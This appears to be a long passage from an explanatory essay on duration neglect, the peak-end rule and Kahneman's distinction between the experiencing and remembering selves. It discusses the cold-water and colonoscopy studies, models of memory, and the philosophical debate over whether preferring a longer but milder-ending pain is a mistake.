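General beliefs can still influence memories of familiar kinds of pain. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, describe research by McFarland, Ross and DeCourville in which women kept daily records of pain and distress. The records showed little or no increase during menstruation, but the women later remembered one, consistent with their beliefs about menstruation. In another study, women who had never given birth rated the intensity of labour pain the same as women who had, so the mothers' ratings may have reflected general beliefs rather than accurate memories.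 The results of Chajut and colleagues are harder to explain this way because women's memories varied with their own earlier ratings, whereas a general belief about labour would be much the same whatever those ratings had been.

### Why duration drops out

Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed that people judge an episode from a few snapshots. Kahneman later described this as judging a whole category by a typical member, as when someone pictures a typical sheep without thinking about the size of the flock. The peak and the end are good candidates for the typical moment, but the explanation doesn't require them, so it would also fit the holiday study, where the most memorable day was a better predictor.

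If people judge an experience from snapshots, what they recall should predict their judgement better than what actually happened. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, tested this with sequences of seven numbers, each shown for one and a half seconds. A sequence was worth the average of its numbers in a made-up currency, and participants bid for it in an auction designed so that the best strategy was to bid what they thought it was worth. In the second of two experiments, 88 people both bid for each sequence and recalled as many of its numbers as they could.

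For most of these people, the numbers they had seen best predicted their bids, either alone or together with the ones they recalled. Only a few seemed to rely on recall alone. The rest must have been keeping some kind of running average as the numbers appeared. This took effort. In the first experiment, people who knew they might have to do either task recalled 50% of the numbers, compared with 61% for people who only had to remember them. The researchers calculated that people would have earned more by concentrating on remembering the numbers and working out their bids afterwards.

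Participants judged numbers on a screen, which are very different from pain, and were told to value each sequence by its average, so the experiments can't explain why people average feelings when they could add them. They do suggest that people can form an overall score during a sequence instead of afterwards. If people also keep a running score of their experiences, the remembering self's verdict is partly formed during the experience, and better recall would not be enough to correct it.

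Some duration neglect may come from the question researchers ask. In *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?* (2000), Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein proposed two ways this could happen. First, people may follow the ordinary rules of conversation. A patient asked how bad the pain was may reasonably take the question to be about intensity, just as someone asked how hot a bath was would not give a higher number for a longer bath. Second, people may adjust the scale to the kind of thing they are judging. "Very unpleasant" may mean very unpleasant for a brief test in one case and for an hour-long operation in another, so the same answer can cover different amounts of pain.

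In four parallel studies, Ariely and Loewenstein found that people paid more attention to duration when the response format left less room for either habit. This fits the earlier finding that people rarely neglect duration when they choose directly between two series of discomfort ratings, where the comparison makes an extra five minutes easier to evaluate.

The wording of a question can't explain everything, however. When the students in the cold-water experiment chose which trial to repeat, they were not interpreting a rating scale, yet Kahneman and colleagues found that most chose the longer one.

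Scharbert and colleagues compared two further theories by varying how concrete their questions were. One theory is that people use peaks and endings as a mental shortcut, so a question that makes them think harder should weaken the effect. The other is that the effect comes from recalling particular events, so a concrete question should strengthen it, because a vague one lets people answer from a general idea of how they usually feel. Single moments had no significant effect on answers to the most concrete question, which favours the shortcut theory. But people's happiest day and happiest week did affect those answers, so the results are inconclusive.

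### A memory for approach and avoidance

Animals seem to neglect duration too, which makes an explanation based purely on language less likely. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes experiments in which a light warned rats that an electric shock was coming. The rats learned to fear the light, and their fear depended on the intensity of the shock, while the shock's duration had little or no effect. He suggests that human memory inherits this neglect of duration from a system that evolved to guide animals towards good things and away from bad ones.

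Such a system might leave out time because the intensity of a pain is more useful to remember than its duration. An animal that has burned itself needs to know how badly fire can hurt. How long the pain lasted depends largely on how quickly the animal got away, and that may change next time. In 2000, Barbara Fredrickson, who ran the film experiments with Kahneman, made a related suggestion about people. She proposed that they learn from the peak how much they must be able to cope with if the experience happens again, and that they can't be certain they have been through the worst until it ends.

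This would account for the peak's influence and perhaps the end's, but it explains averaging poorly. An animal that averaged a dangerous encounter with the calm minutes around it would learn to be less afraid than it should. The explanation was also made up after the results were known, and different results could probably have been explained just as plausibly.

The neuroscientists Martin Vestergaard and Wolfram Schultz have a more exact proposal about the mechanism. In Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, they model a person who adds up value as it arrives but loses part of the running total all the time, like someone filling a leaky bucket. At each step:

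new total = (1 − *a*) × old total + latest value

Here *a* is the fraction that leaks away between one value and the next. If *a* is zero, the result is an ordinary sum. If *a* is larger, recent values count for more because less of them has had time to leak.

Suppose someone sees three coins worth 3, 2 and 1, in that order, and the running total loses a fifth of its value before each new coin is added. The total goes from 3 to 4.4 to 4.52. For two coins worth 2 and then 3, it goes from 2 to 4.6. The second set is worth less (5 against 6), and both its coins also appear in the first set, but it ends with the higher total because its coins increase in value.

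Vestergaard and Schultz found that people make this kind of mistake even when real money depends on their choices. They first used an auction to measure how much 61 men valued virtual coins of different sizes. In the main choice experiment, 41 of these men watched two sequences of coins and chose the one they wanted. One sequence contained all the coins in the other plus some extra ones. The men systematically preferred sequences that grew in value to better ones that declined. Those whose running totals seemed to lose value more slowly made fewer mistakes.

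If half the total leaks away between the 1992 study's discomfort ratings, the model gives 2-5-8 a final total of 11 and 2-5-8-4 a final total of 9.5, so the longer episode seems milder, as participants judged it. If only a fifth leaks away, the totals are 13.3 and 14.6, and the longer episode seems worse. In a steady episode, the total climbs and then levels off. If every rating is 5 and half the total leaks away each time, it levels off near 10. The model thus produces duration neglect for long episodes without using snapshots or a special rule for endings.

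The leak account has more trouble explaining early peaks. A fast leak would erase the effect of a sharp pain at the start of a long procedure, but in the Toronto trial, pain in the first three minutes predicted patients' memories as well as pain in the last three. The coins appeared about a third of a second apart, and people may not judge them the same way they remember half an hour in hospital.

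Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) later scanned the brains of 27 volunteers during a similar task to look for signs of these values (*Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*). Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and reward, tracked the overall value of a sequence fairly accurately. Activity in the anterior insula, which often responds to unpleasant events, was associated with marking a sequence down when its value had declined. The amygdala signal was stronger in people who chose well, and the insula signal was stronger in people who chose badly.

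If this is right, the brain has something close to the correct total value, and a dislike of decline then distorts the choice. This resembles the behaviour of the cold-water students who knew which trial was longer and chose it anyway. But the brain evidence comes from a small study of people watching coins, and activity that accompanies a judgement may not cause it.

### From memory to later choices

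Read and Loewenstein's experiment suggests that later choices do not always match remembered utility. Participants put a hand in ice water and either concentrated on the sensation or distracted themselves from it. Immediately afterwards or a week later, the researchers offered them various sums of money to endure more of the pain for various lengths of time. They measured how much pain people would accept for the money, which is a form of decision utility.

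The theory behind the experiment was that pain has two parts, the sensation and the distress it causes. Earlier research had found that distraction, surprisingly, made cold pain more distressing. Read and Loewenstein expected distress to fade quickly from memory and knowledge of the sensation to last. They therefore predicted that the distracted participants would be the less willing group straight afterwards, but would become more willing as the week went by.

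Straight after the ice water, the distracted group was willing to accept less pain than the group that had concentrated on it. A week later, the distracted group was willing to accept more. A person's choice may thus depend on when someone asks, and the remembering self's preference is less stable than talk of a single preference suggests.

A third group only read a description of the procedure. They estimated the intensity of the pain about as highly as the people who had felt it, but they were more willing to accept it. Knowing how intense a pain is evidently affects a choice less than having recently felt it. Read and Loewenstein mention a similar finding in a 1984 study of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they did not want an anaesthetic for the next birth, then changed their minds. There is little other evidence that women forget how much labour hurts, and in one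 well-controlled study they remembered it as worse than it had been. The memory may instead lose some of its effect on their decisions.

Choices also determine which memories a person will have next. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, study this with a mathematical model of someone who chooses repeatedly between two options, such as two restaurants, and remembers only the best experience at each. The model leaves out the end half of the peak-end rule. If *A* and *B* are the best experiences so far at the two restaurants, the probability of choosing the first is

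e^(*A*/*T*) / (e^(*A*/*T*) + e^(*B*/*T*))

where *T* is the amount of randomness in the choice. When *T* is small, the person nearly always goes where the best memory is. When it is large, they choose almost by tossing a coin.

But the best of many visits is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose that the quality of a meal follows an exponential distribution, in which most meals are ordinary and a few are superb, with an average of 1 at the first restaurant and 0.5 at the second. The typical best meal after *n* visits has a quality of the average times the natural logarithm of *n*, which is about 2.3 after ten visits to the better restaurant and about 3.5 after a thousand visits to the worse one. Someone who happened to start at the worse restaurant can therefore remember it more fondly than the better one just from going there so often, and every further visit can only improve that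 memory.

With almost no randomness, about half of the simulated diners stay at the worse restaurant forever, and the average meal is worth 0.75. As *T* increases, more of them try the other restaurant often enough to discover that it is better. At *T* = 0.5 in this example, nearly all of them eventually switch, and the average approaches 1. With more randomness, they also switch eventually, but it takes longer because they keep going back to the worse restaurant.

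The result depends on the assumptions. If there is a limit to how good a meal can be, a visitor to two equally good restaurants will not get stuck in either. But if extraordinarily good meals are common enough, the visitor gets stuck however much randomness there is. Real people also forget, get bored and hear about restaurants from friends. Someone who remembers the whole of each evening, not only its best moment, can still have bad luck at first, but a thousand mediocre dinners would not make the restaurant look better to them.

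## Is it a mistake to prefer the longer pain, and should a doctor follow that preference?

A diner who keeps going back to the worse restaurant because of one superb meal is making an understandable mistake. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues took the same view of the students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial. Their argument has three premises:

1. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, followed by half a minute more.
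2. Nothing about the long trial made up for the extra half minute.
3. Extra pain with nothing to make up for it cannot make an episode better (temporal monotonicity).

If all three are true, the long trial was worse, and the students who chose it made a mistake. The researchers point out that none of the students would have chosen it if they had been trying to minimize their pain.

The students broke no rule of logic, since a person can consistently prefer the gentler ending. Kahneman (1997), in *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption*, separates logical tests of rationality, which check whether a person's preferences are consistent with each other, from substantive tests, which compare a choice with an independent evaluation of its outcomes. The students fail only a substantive test, and only if the long trial was worse for them.

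### Did anything make up for the extra pain?

The students' ratings for the first minute were almost the same in both trials, so the long trial included the pain of the short one, at least on average. But the students were choosing a third trial, already knowing something about what was coming. Expecting relief may make the first minute easier to bear, and expecting a longer trial may make it harder. The third trial never took place, so we cannot tell from the ratings which effect is larger.

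In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues considered several things that might have made the long trial worth choosing, but the evidence was against all of them. The students didn't seem to want more pain, since every one of them pulled his hand out as soon as he was free to. None described the last half minute, when the water warmed, as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so counting it as a pleasure makes the long trial look even worse.

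Some of this evidence comes from interviews, and Kahneman himself has explained why people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable. In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, he described people who open a window because a hypnotist told them to and then explain that the room felt very warm. He concluded that making sense of a judgement is a different mental activity from making it. The students may therefore have liked something about the long trial without being able to say what it was.

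The researchers also used a thought experiment in which the experimenter offers the students a dry towel after 60 seconds in the cold water. They did not believe that the students who chose the long trial would refuse the towel and keep a hand in the slowly warming water. They were probably right, and the example is a good one because it offers the same choice again. Taking the towel amounts to choosing the short trial, and refusing it amounts to choosing the long one.

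But people in pain tend to want it to stop, whatever they would gain by continuing. If a dentist offered to stop halfway through a filling, many patients would accept, and most of them would regret it. The towel example makes it very likely that the extra pain was unwelcome at the time, but it doesn't show whether something later made up for it.

### Comparing the two side by side

Kahneman and colleagues had better evidence from their unpublished experiments with hypothetical records of pain. People who saw a long and a short trial side by side almost always chose the short one.

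Kahneman gave Voorhoeve another example of how comparison can expose a mistake. People read about a man shot during a robbery and decided how much compensation he should get. The typical award was $100,000 higher if the shooting happened in a shop he didn't normally use. That case is more poignant because it is easier to imagine the man having gone elsewhere. But people don't regard poignancy as a good reason for higher compensation, and Kahneman thought the difference would disappear if they considered the two cases together.

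Preferring the long trial also resembles Kahneman's best-known example of a mistake. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In both examples, people misjudge how something compares with the same thing plus an addition. The laws of probability are enough to prove the mistake about Linda, but proving a mistake about the cold water also requires the value judgement that adding pain makes an episode worse.

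Kahneman had doubts about comparisons as a research method. In a debate with two critics, Ariely and Loewenstein, published as *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), he objected that showing people experiences of systematically different lengths reminds them of duration, which they might otherwise overlook, and hints that the experimenter expects it to matter. In ordinary life, he said, people usually evaluate events one at a time.

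This objection is strong when we use comparisons to learn how people normally choose. It is weaker when we want to know what they would choose on reflection, because then we want them to notice what they had overlooked. The hint is still a problem, because someone who sees two records that differ only in an extra stretch of pain can easily guess which answer looks sensible.

A record on paper also contains only pain over time. Someone choosing between two such records has no memory of either experience and no sense of having coped with it. The comparison shows that people accept temporal monotonicity when they have only pain to consider. A more direct test would have been to tell each student, after he had chosen, exactly how the trials differed and let him choose again. The experimenters explained everything to the students only after the experiment was over.

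Ariely and Loewenstein also argued that ignoring the length of a past experience leads to bad choices only when people do not know how long the next one will last, cannot decide its length themselves, and can expect it to be about as long as the previous one. They thought these conditions rarely occurred together.

Colonoscopy often fails the last condition. Its length varies widely, and Ariely and Loewenstein concluded, after asking four experts, that the length of one colonoscopy probably doesn't predict the length of the same patient's next. So a patient who ignores how long the last one took when deciding whether to have another may not be making a mistake. The students had less excuse, because the experimenter had promised to repeat one of the two trials exactly.

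### Other explanations of the choice

Some philosophers doubt that the preference is irrational. In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, Beardman (2000) offers several other interpretations of Kahneman's results and argues that each points to a different value that matters when we act on someone else's behalf. In a blog post, *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher recommends the paper for showing that preferences about past experiences may be more sophisticated than they first seem.

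The students said that the long trial had been easier to cope with, and people may care about how well they bear pain as well as how much it hurts. If so, a trial that ends with the pain under control has an advantage that the discomfort ratings don't measure. People may also value improvement for its own sake. The 1993 paper cites research in which people's satisfaction depended partly on how fast things were getting better or worse.

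But the answers about coping may not be independent evidence. Participants who mistakenly thought the long trial had been less cold at its worst also tended to say it was easier to cope with (a correlation of .62). One favourable impression of the long trial probably influenced both answers. If so, "easier to cope with" may restate the preference for the long trial rather than explain it.

Gustafson (2000), in *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences*, agrees with Beardman that a false memory of pain need not make a person's later preferences irrational. Gustafson draws on pain science to support this view, and also speculates about why it makes biological sense to prefer experiences with a milder peak and ending.

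But a biological explanation doesn't justify the preference. Kahneman and colleagues noted in 1997 that natural selection increases fitness and need not maximize pleasure or minimize pain. A preference that helped our ancestors survive could still lead a student to choose extra pain with no benefit.

### Is a milder memory worth some pain?

A milder memory is the most obvious thing that could make up for the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues (1993) reject this as an explanation of the students' choice. They say the students picked the trial whose memory they disliked less, and were not deliberately accepting pain to get a better memory. But the milder memory could still benefit the students, even if they didn't choose the longer trial to get it.

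In a footnote to his 1997 paper, Kahneman accepts that temporal monotonicity does not apply if the added pain changes what the person feels afterwards, including relief, after-glow and the feelings that come with later recollection. He adds that the whole analysis becomes harder to apply when people get much of their pleasure or pain from memories.

This exception makes little difference to the cold-water experiment, because few people will brood for years over holding a hand in cold water for a minute. It matters more in medicine. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that patients' memories are sometimes worth improving because the memories themselves are unpleasant.

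Figures from the Toronto colonoscopy trial allow a rough estimate of how much a milder memory would have to help to offset the extra pain. If a pain-minute is one minute at level 1 on the ten-point pain scale, three extra minutes at 1.7, the extended group's final pain rating, add about 5 pain-minutes. Those patients later remembered the procedure as half a point less unpleasant than the other group did. If thinking about it also felt half a point less unpleasant, about ten minutes of such thought over the rest of their lives would offset the added pain.

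That is too generous, because remembering a pain rarely feels as bad as having it. If the difference in distress were only a tenth as large, it would take about 100 minutes of remembering. A patient who dreads the next appointment for weeks could easily spend that long thinking about the last one, but someone who hardly thinks about it would gain almost nothing.

The milder memory is therefore a real benefit, but its size varies greatly between patients. Preferring the longer cold-water trial still looks like a mistake for most students, because they had little to gain from a better memory of it. A patient whose memories of treatment cause lasting distress would not be making a mistake by preferring a longer procedure that left a milder memory.

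### Broome's surgeon

In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) considers what a surgeon should do about such preferences when she has finished a painful procedure and can either stop the pain immediately or let it continue at a lower level for a while. If the pain tails off, the patient will judge the whole procedure less bad. Broome thinks the surgeon should stop the pain immediately, and reports that Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend the extra pain either.

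Broome wondered why this seems right, given that we are more willing to follow people's judgements about pleasant experiences. A short concert that ends soon after its best piece can leave a better impression than a longer one that continues with pleasant but less exciting music. If someone prefers the short concert, Broome thinks most of us would say she should have it, even though she would get less enjoyment in total.

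He suggests that pain is different because it is bad in itself. There should be as little of it as possible, no matter who feels it, when it comes in a life or where it falls in a painful episode. Enjoyment is valuable because it is nice for the person having it, so we value it according to how that person values it.

Broome and Kahneman agree about the surgeon, but for different reasons that lead to different answers about the concert. Temporal monotonicity applies to pleasure too, so by Kahneman's argument the listener who thinks the shorter concert was better is making the same kind of mistake as the cold-water students, if she enjoyed the extra music. Broome would respect her preference.

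Broome sees a similar asymmetry in how people think about having children. Nearly everyone agrees that a couple should not have a child whose life would be full of pain, but many people see no duty to have a child who would have plenty of fun. Broome says the evidence is that this asymmetry can't be made coherent. One difficulty is that every child will feel some pain, so if pain counts against having a child and fun never counts in favour, it would always be wrong to have one.

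Beardman argues against Broome's explanation and doubts his intuition that adding the extra pain would be wrong. One weakness in the explanation is that causing pain can be justified even if pain is bad in itself. Surgeons often cause pain for some benefit, so the badness of pain only means that they need a good enough reason. It is still unsettled whether a better memory is a good enough reason.

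Broome's principle can even support prolonging the procedure. Suppose an abrupt ending would leave the patient with painful flashbacks, and a few extra minutes of mild pain would prevent them. If there should be as little pain as possible, wherever it falls in a life, the surgeon should add those minutes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether all pain is bad in itself. In *The Badness of Pain*, Bradford notes that people sometimes treat pain as bad only because of what it leads to, and sometimes even welcome it. *Passé Pains* discusses routine discomforts that a person no longer minds. Its author still finds air turbulence uncomfortable, but after hundreds of flights can read or work during it without being bothered.

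If discomfort matters only when a person minds it, a patient who hardly minds the last minutes of a colonoscopy loses little if the doctor prolongs them. But this depends on how the patient feels during those minutes, so it gives the doctor no reason to rely on the patient's later verdict. It also does little to justify preferring the longer cold-water trial, because the end was still distinctly unpleasant and the students' haste to take their hands out suggests that they minded it.

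The post *Preferring more pain to less* asks whether misjudging how much you have suffered is like being wrong about other parts of your life. For example, if your family pretended to be fond of you but secretly ridiculed you, your life would be worse than you believed, even if you never found out.

Undiscovered ridicule and badly remembered pain seem similar in that the person's verdict leaves out something that happened. But the patient felt every minute of the procedure, whereas the victim never felt the ridicule. Anyone who thinks undiscovered ridicule makes a life worse should find it easier to accept that badly remembered pain does too.

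Other philosophers think the problem is less serious than Kahneman suggested. Perrett (1999), in a paper also called *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma, though they may have surprising implications for our unexamined assumptions about pain. Gustafson also concludes that the experiments place no pressing moral demand on doctors.

The doctor faces no dilemma if the patient's later preference is only a mistake about the amount of pain, because a doctor has no duty to act on a mistake. Nor is there a dilemma if the gentler ending makes the procedure better overall, because then the doctor should offer it. The choice is difficult when the extra minutes do some harm and the better memory does some good, because the doctor has to estimate how much of each.

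### What would a return visit have to be worth?

Redelmeier and colleagues hoped that extending the procedure would lead more patients to come back for another colonoscopy. This medical reason for extending it holds even if the patient's memory is inaccurate and the longer procedure is no better in itself.

Three extra minutes at pain level 1.7 add 5.1 pain-minutes to a procedure. If the extension really caused the trial's five-point difference in return rates (53% against 48%), doctors would have to extend 20 procedures to gain one return visit, adding 102 pain-minutes in total. The extension would be worthwhile only if the benefit of that visit outweighed the added pain.

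The calculation treats a minute at level 8 as four times as bad as a minute at level 2, but patients may not have meant that by their ratings. The answer also depends heavily on the length of the extension and the kind of patient. The 1997 paper describes the extension as lasting about a minute, much less than the three-minute maximum. The table shows how much a return visit would have to be worth in pain-minutes.

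| Patients | Difference in return rate | Three extra minutes | One extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 points | 102 | 34 |
| With few of the usual reasons to return | 11 points | 46 | 15 |
| With more of the usual reasons to return | 1 point | 510 | 170 |

A return visit also means another colonoscopy, and a colonoscopy caused patients in the trial close to 100 pain-minutes on average. With three extra minutes and a five-point difference, the medical benefit would therefore have to outweigh about 200 pain-minutes from the extensions and the visit combined.

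A useful colonoscopy could easily be worth that much. The 2003 paper puts a 50-year-old's risk of dying from bowel cancer by the age of 80 at 2.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that a return visit lowers this risk by 0.1 percentage points and that such a death shortens life by ten years. Ten years contain about 3.5 million waking minutes, so the visit saves 3,500 minutes on average. Even if we count a minute of ordinary life as only a tenth as good as a pain-minute is bad, those minutes are worth 350 pain-minutes.

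The weakest part of the argument is the five-point difference, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the unadjusted comparison runs from 13% lower odds of returning to 59% higher odds. Since 48% of patients returned after the usual ending, the extension could have lowered the return rate by as much as three or four points or raised it by as much as eleven or twelve. If the extension has no effect on the return rate, the medical value of another colonoscopy cannot justify the extra pain, however great that value is.

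Bringing back someone who does not need another colonoscopy also causes more pain and achieves nothing. If a reminder letter would bring back just as many people, the doctor could get the same benefit without the extra discomfort.

The medical argument is strongest for patients who need another examination and might otherwise stay away, but even for them it is unproven.

### Would it work if the patient knew?

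A doctor should normally ask before adding pain that has no direct medical purpose. The 1993 paper predicts that few patients would agree to more pain solely to improve a future memory. But the cold-water results suggest that most patients who had experienced both the shorter and longer versions of a procedure would choose to repeat the longer one. We usually trust a choice based on experience more than one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues asked how much weight such a choice deserves when it results from a faulty evaluation, and thought there might be no straightforward answer.

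These patients know what both procedures felt like, but their experience does not help them judge how much duration matters, because they compare the procedures using memories in which duration has little weight. A patient who reads a description in advance knows that one procedure lasts longer, but not how either will feel. A doctor could combine the two kinds of knowledge by telling a patient who has had both procedures how they compared in pain and length, then asking which they would prefer next time.

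A patient's preference can also depend on when the doctor asks. *Preferring more pain to less* points out that none of us would agree to a longer procedure while in pain, but that we might later envy a friend whose doctor extended hers without asking. The doctor can partly avoid this problem by asking before the procedure, when the patient can consider the later benefit without being in pain.

Patients in the Toronto trial gave written consent to take part, and a hospital ethics committee approved the study. But the staff kept the extension secret, even staying in position at the end so that patients would not notice anything unusual. That secrecy was reasonable in an approved experiment, but in routine use the doctor would be adding discomfort to influence the patient's later decisions without the patient knowing. Even if the patient benefited, they would have no chance to refuse.

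We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the method works when patients know about it. Knowing about the extra minutes might not spoil the effect, because in the cold-water experiment, students' beliefs about which immersion was longer had little to do with their choices. But the students did not know why one immersion was longer. Ariely and colleagues also agree that people take duration into account when something draws their attention to it, as a doctor would by announcing three extra minutes.

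The explanation could also change what the experience means to the patient. Ariely and colleagues think the meaning of an experience is often the most important thing people remember about it, and give the example of a colonoscopy in which the doctors found a polyp. One patient might remember that the doctor took care to end gently, while another might remember that the doctor kept the tube in for no medical reason.

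Researchers could test this by openly offering the extension to one group of patients, recording how many accept, and comparing the group's memories and return rates with those of patients who had the usual ending. The 1993 prediction was about patients whose only benefit would be a better memory. Patients might answer differently if the extension also made them more likely to return for a test they needed.

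Doctors can often improve the ending without adding any pain. Kahneman and colleagues suggest using differences in how quickly painkillers start to work and how long they last to make relief gradual. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend being especially gentle at the end of a procedure. If the steps can come in any order, the doctor can also do the most painful one earlier. The patient may then remember the procedure more favourably.

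## Do the two selves have preferences of their own?

A patient can want a procedure to stop during every minute of it, and a week later prefer the longer version. Kahneman describes this as a conflict between two selves, which suggests that the selves have conflicting preferences. But feelings and preferences are different, and it isn't obvious that both selves can have both.

### What it takes to have a preference

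A preference compares one thing with an alternative. It also has to last for a while and have some influence on what the person does, or it would be just a passing mood. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) says that people who favour something in the fullest sense find it pleasant to think about, are disposed to bring it about, and see it as good. To prefer one thing to another is to favour it more. Bykvist doubts that anyone has attitudes towards an instant with no duration, but accepts that people can have them towards a short period.

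The experiencing self has at least one preference, which is whether its present experience should continue. Someone with a hand in cold water wants the cold to stop, and someone absorbed in a game wants it to go on. Kahneman and Riis propose measuring well-being by asking people whether they feel impatient for their present situation to end or would rather it continued, then averaging the answers over a long period. The same question works for pain, boredom, sensory pleasure and deep concentration.

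Such a wish is about the present and can influence action immediately, as when the man with amnesia snatches his hand away from the toaster. It may last only seconds, although it can keep coming back for an hour.

Kahneman and Riis admit that the answers also depend on what people expect to happen next. A commuter who is comfortable on a train may be impatient to arrive because friends are waiting. The working women in their Texas survey reported some impatience 55% of the time but negative feelings such as anger or frustration only 34% of the time, so for at least a fifth of the time they were impatient without reporting any of those feelings. The women gave these reports while reconstructing the previous day, so even this evidence about momentary wishes comes from memory.

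Wanting an episode to stop is different from preferring one episode to another. In the cold-water experiment, a student presumably wanted his hand out of the water 20 seconds into either trial, and again 80 seconds into the long one. At none of these moments did he have to compare 60 seconds of cold with 90. When Kahneman and Riis write that the long trial is clearly worse from the point of view of the experiencing self, they are reporting a calculation of total utility. That calculation may be the right way to decide which trial was better for the student, but it doesn't show that some part of him preferred the short one.

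The remembering self meets the conditions more easily. It compares whole episodes, lasts longer than a moment, and influences what people do next. Kahneman and Riis cite a 2003 study by Wirtz and colleagues in which how much people remembered enjoying a holiday predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, while the enjoyment they reported at the time did not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, an account of one of Kahneman's talks, also describes the remembering self as controlling decisions. The remembering self's preferences are not perfectly stable, as Read and Loewenstein's ice-water experiment showed.

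Data on choices between past experiences are mainly evidence about the remembering self. If a patient goes back to the surgeon whose operation they remember as milder, we can't infer that the experiencing self agreed with the choice, or that it preferred the other surgeon.

However, the remembering self may want the same thing as the experiencing self. The cold-water students who chose the long trial apparently wanted less discomfort but were wrong about which trial had less of it. A traveller who chooses a holiday for the stories she will tell afterwards, on the other hand, wants something besides a pleasant fortnight.

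### One person at different times

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare offered a way to describe these conflicts without two selves. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished what I want now for now, what I will want then for then, and what I want now for then. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives the example of someone who wants the doctor to tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment. A present preference can also be about the past, since the same person might wish they had not spent all their money on the lottery yesterday.

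In these terms, the cold-water student who chooses the long trial has a now-for-then preference. If the experimenter actually ran a third trial, the student would have a then-for-then preference to take his hand out, and in the long trial he would go on wanting this for another half minute. The same student has both preferences, but at different times.

Hare also required people to have an overriding preference for satisfying, as far as possible, what they want now for now and what they will want then for then, as Hajdin (1990) notes in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*. By this rule, the student should choose the short trial. Hajdin says the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It also has an awkward consequence in an example that Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, in which someone wants to give money to Oxfam later in life, even if they have become too selfish by then to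 want to. Hare's rule would give that wish no weight of its own.

Bykvist arranges such attitudes in a table. Suppose a woman goes on a hard mountain walk and thinks about it during the following month. Positive numbers mean that she favours a period, and negative numbers mean that she disfavours it.

| | Attitude to the walk | Attitude to the following month |
|---|---|---|
| During the walk | −3 | 2 |
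| During the following month | 4 | 1 |

One woman has two attitudes towards the same walk, −3 and 4, and Kahneman calls the difference between them a conflict between two selves. Bykvist sometimes speaks of a person's self at a particular time, but only as shorthand for what the person favours then.

Bykvist argues that how good a period is for someone depends only on their attitude to it at the time. The walk therefore counts as −3 and the following month as 1. Being glad of the walk later can make her life as a whole better, but it doesn't make the walk itself any better for her.

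The numbers stand for attitudes, which can differ from moment utility. A walker's sore feet give the moment some negative utility, but she may still want to be exactly where she is, and would then answer "continue" to the question that Kahneman and Riis propose. Someone who restates the conflict in terms of preferences therefore has to say whether the walker's pain or her wish to go on matters more.

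People's attitudes can also conflict when their memories are accurate. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a man who achieves all the goals of his youth and in old age looks back on them with disgust. He could remember his youth correctly and still think he had wasted it, because his values have changed. The cold-water student, by contrast, might change his mind if he learned how long each trial had lasted.

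### Looking back is also an experience

The strongest objection to the picture of two selves is that looking back is itself an experience, a point Kahneman conceded to an interviewer. When the walker thinks fondly of the mountain a month later, she is as much an experiencing self as she was during the walk. Kahneman and Riis say that judging one's life affects one's feelings, at least while the thought lasts.

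A reader made a similar comment on *The remembering self vs the experiencing self* (Pollock, 2012), a blog post about Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The reader wrote that someone who looks back on a string of regrets feels the pain of those regrets in the present. Another reader pointed out that Kahneman doesn't really believe we have two selves. Pollock replied that he was more willing than Kahneman to take the idea of two selves at face value, because he thought there might be a genuine ethical conflict between them.

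A single self can have a conflict of this kind. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues in *The sense of the self*, in the London Review of Books, that having conflicting desires is one of the most vivid ways of experiencing oneself as single, since a person feels the conflict precisely because both desires are hers. This fits someone who can't decide between the beach and the mountains for a holiday better than it fits the walker, who hates the walk on Saturday, loves it a month later, and may never feel torn. She faces a conflict only when she considers both attitudes together, for example when deciding whether to go again.

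If looking back is just one more experience, the remembering self has no separate happiness to weigh against the experiencing self's. But when the walker thinks "it was worth it", she is also making a judgement about the walk, and how pleasant the thought is doesn't settle whether it is true. The gap between total and remembered utility remains, and she still has to decide how much to trust her later judgement.

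### The holiday that leaves no memories

Kahneman uses a thought experiment to separate the value of an experience from the value of remembering it. He asks whether you would choose the same holiday if you knew that, at the end, all your photographs would be destroyed and you would take a drug that erased your memories of the trip. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he also asks how much you would pay for this holiday compared with one you would remember.

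Pollock would normally choose a challenging hike in Newfoundland, but would be inclined to pick a tropical beach if he were going to forget the holiday. The blog post *The Unreliable Narrator* describes a stronger reaction. Its author was sure of enjoying the forgotten holiday but felt little more than indifference to that enjoyment. According to Shortform's *Remembering Self*, a commercial summary of Kahneman's ideas, most people would decline such a holiday. This is weak evidence, and people could decline without being indifferent to the enjoyment, because a holiday takes time and money and the same fortnight at home would leave some memories.

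Kahneman thinks that anyone who would change their plans has a conflict between their two selves. But a person who only wants as much enjoyment as possible could change their plans too. Suppose the hike would give Pollock 40 units of enjoyment while it lasted and 30 more from remembering it, and the beach would give him 60 and 5. If he keeps his memories, the hike gives him more enjoyment, by 70 units to 65. If he is going to forget everything, the beach gives him more, by 60 to 40. He wants as much enjoyment as possible in both cases, and the drug changes which holiday provides more of it.

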